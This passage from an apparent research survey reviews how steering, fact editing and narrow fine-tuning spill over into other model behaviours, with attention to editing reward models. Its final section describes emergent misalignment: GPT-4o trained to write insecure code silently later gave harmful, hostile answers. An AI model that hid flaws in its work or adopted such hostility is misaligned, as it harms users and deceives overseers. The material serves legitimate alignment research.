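Entanglement between two values could be specific to that pair. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied ten values, including honesty, privacy, helpfulness and autonomy, using requests that bring two of them into conflict. For example, a request to write about a friend's breakup with all the details she supplied sets privacy against autonomy. For each pair, they found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that shifts the balance between the two values. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores could range from −100 to 100.

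They then steered each of ten conflicts with the directions from the other nine. In 86% of these 90 combinations, the other conflict's direction shifted the balance by more than 10 points between the negative and the positive setting. They also built directions for eight pairs using only data from other pairs. These shifted the balance by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for the pairs' own directions and 3.2 for random ones.

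Che and Wu think the models have a common axis that mainly sets helpfulness and autonomy against protective values such as privacy and harmlessness. Conflicts between two protective values depended on it less. Training a model to protect privacy more would therefore probably also make it less helpful on other sensitive requests, even if no training example mentioned them.

The steering results come from one layer of one model, with one language model as the judge and no margins of error. Some individual random directions also caused large shifts. Responses became less coherent under stronger steering, which may therefore damage a model in ways unrelated to values.

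### No general map of side effects

If the same edit always had the same side effects, researchers could work them out once and warn everyone else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, found nothing so convenient. They applied five steering methods to three models with two to eight billion parameters, aiming to change refusals, hallucination or social bias. They then tested the models on 18 datasets that also cover sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their measure of spillover is the typical size of the change on everything the edit wasn't meant to affect:

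spillover = √( average of (score after − score before)² )

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, so a model that improved on one test and got worse on another doesn't look unchanged.

The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B agree more with right-leaning ones. Two methods both made Llama invent fewer facts, but one made it contradict the supplied text less often and the other more often. Edits to refusals affected the widest range of other behaviours.

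The one fairly stable pattern was that spillover was largest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgements, where it exceeded 10 points in Llama and reached about 5 in the other models. It stayed below 2 points for reasoning. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped, while those for reasoning were separate.

The effect on reasoning was small partly because the researchers, by default, rejected any setting that changed a model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination worked better, but the spillover often more than doubled. Dang and colleagues chose their steering strength by how closely the model matched a country, which may be one reason their losses on knowledge questions were larger.

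Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target examples. For refusals, this had the full effect of unfiltered steering, with about as little spillover as filtered steering. It worked badly for bias because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions, so the steering turned on too often. Developers could adapt both precautions to reward models by rejecting edits that change score gaps on ordinary pairs, or by applying an edit only to certain prompts.

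### Editing facts

Facts should be easier to change than values. An edit that updates the name of a company's chief executive has a clear target, and almost every other answer should stay the same. Fact editing is a better comparison than steering for retraining a reward model because, like retraining, it usually changes the model's weights.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made long sequences of such edits and tested the models on world knowledge, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. In Llama 2 7B, most methods did little harm for the first 20 edits, though one ruined the model in fewer than ten. After that, several methods caused rapid decline, and only a few could make hundreds of edits or more without doing so. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

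The different abilities declined to roughly the same extent, which looks more like general damage to the weights. If editing had damaged particular skills that shared features with the edited facts, we would expect some abilities to fall much further than others, as they did after steering. If an edited reward model's accuracy has fallen everywhere, the change to the weights was probably too large or poorly controlled, and a gentler method may help. If accuracy has fallen on only one kind of prompt, the edited preference probably shared features with something the model uses for those prompts.

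Newer methods tolerate many more edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) combines three protections. It trains the model on each new fact together with unrelated preference pairs, to preserve the model's general behaviour. It rehearses a few of the earlier edits at each step. It also removes from each weight update any part along the directions earlier edits used, much as *HPSv3++* does for a reward model. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after a whole dataset of edits, applied one at a time. The model wrote its answers without any help.

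| | States the new fact | States it when the question is reworded | Keeps unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (an older method) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| GRACE (stores edits outside the weights) | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.714 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.209 |
| The new method | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.379 |

GRACE has by far the best score for preserving unrelated answers, but it taught the model almost none of the new facts. As with the neuron edits to reward models, an edit can look precise because it changes very little. The new method taught the model most of the facts and preserved more unrelated answers than AlphaEdit, but its preservation score is still low.

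*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits facts in two stages. It first fine-tunes a few layers on the new fact, stopping once the model has become sufficiently more likely to give it. It then uses GRPO to reward complete answers that state the fact correctly. After 1,000 edits on one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% for AlphaEdit, the best earlier method. Its accuracy on questions that the edits shouldn't have affected fell from 28.5% to 24.4%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven. AlphaEdit lowered that accuracy to 6.8%.

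Both papers also report that general abilities survive better than under earlier methods. Large numbers of edits therefore need not destroy a model, but even these methods don't fully contain the effects of the edits. A developer who changes a reward model's preference might make only one edit, but a preference for length or agreement affects the score of almost every response, while a fact matters to only a handful of questions.

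### Narrow training with broad effects

The damage from fact editing builds up over many small changes. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did.

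The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this, because fine-tuning on the same code didn't have the broad effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly sabotages code probably has other bad intentions, unlike someone who supplies a teaching example on request.

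*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had changed along similar directions. Removing a direction found in one of these models also reduced bad behaviour in others. Cho and colleagues suggest that the effects of the training spread because different kinds of harmfulness lie close together before fine-tuning. That would fit their results, but they haven't yet tested the connection.

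*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) asks whether a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice but behaving well otherwise. It can, if training also penalises changes on other subjects:

loss = loss on the narrow examples + λ · change in predictions on other subjects

Without the penalty, training finds the broad solution, even though the examples cover only one subject. For a weight change of a given size, the narrow solution fits the training examples less well than the broad one, and small random disturbances to the weights degrade it more easily. A change that makes the assistant worse in general is apparently simpler for the network to learn than one that makes it worse only in medicine.

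The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes a reward model on a few hundred pairs that penalise flattery. Lowering the scores of all warm responses would fit those pairs, and might take a smaller change to the weights than lowering scores only for undeserved praise. A similar penalty on changes to the score gaps for other kinds of response should make the narrower change easier to learn. The developer would need examples of everything they want to preserve, and the penalty might weaken the intended edit.

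Reward models may not be as prone to this as the example suggests. Harmful advice on different subjects has an obvious common cause, which language models already represent strongly. A preference for Markdown lists has no similarly broad cause, so training against it might stay narrow without any penalty. Training against agreement with the user may be less likely to stay narrow, because agreement is close to politeness, helpfulness and deference, all of which developers may want to keep.
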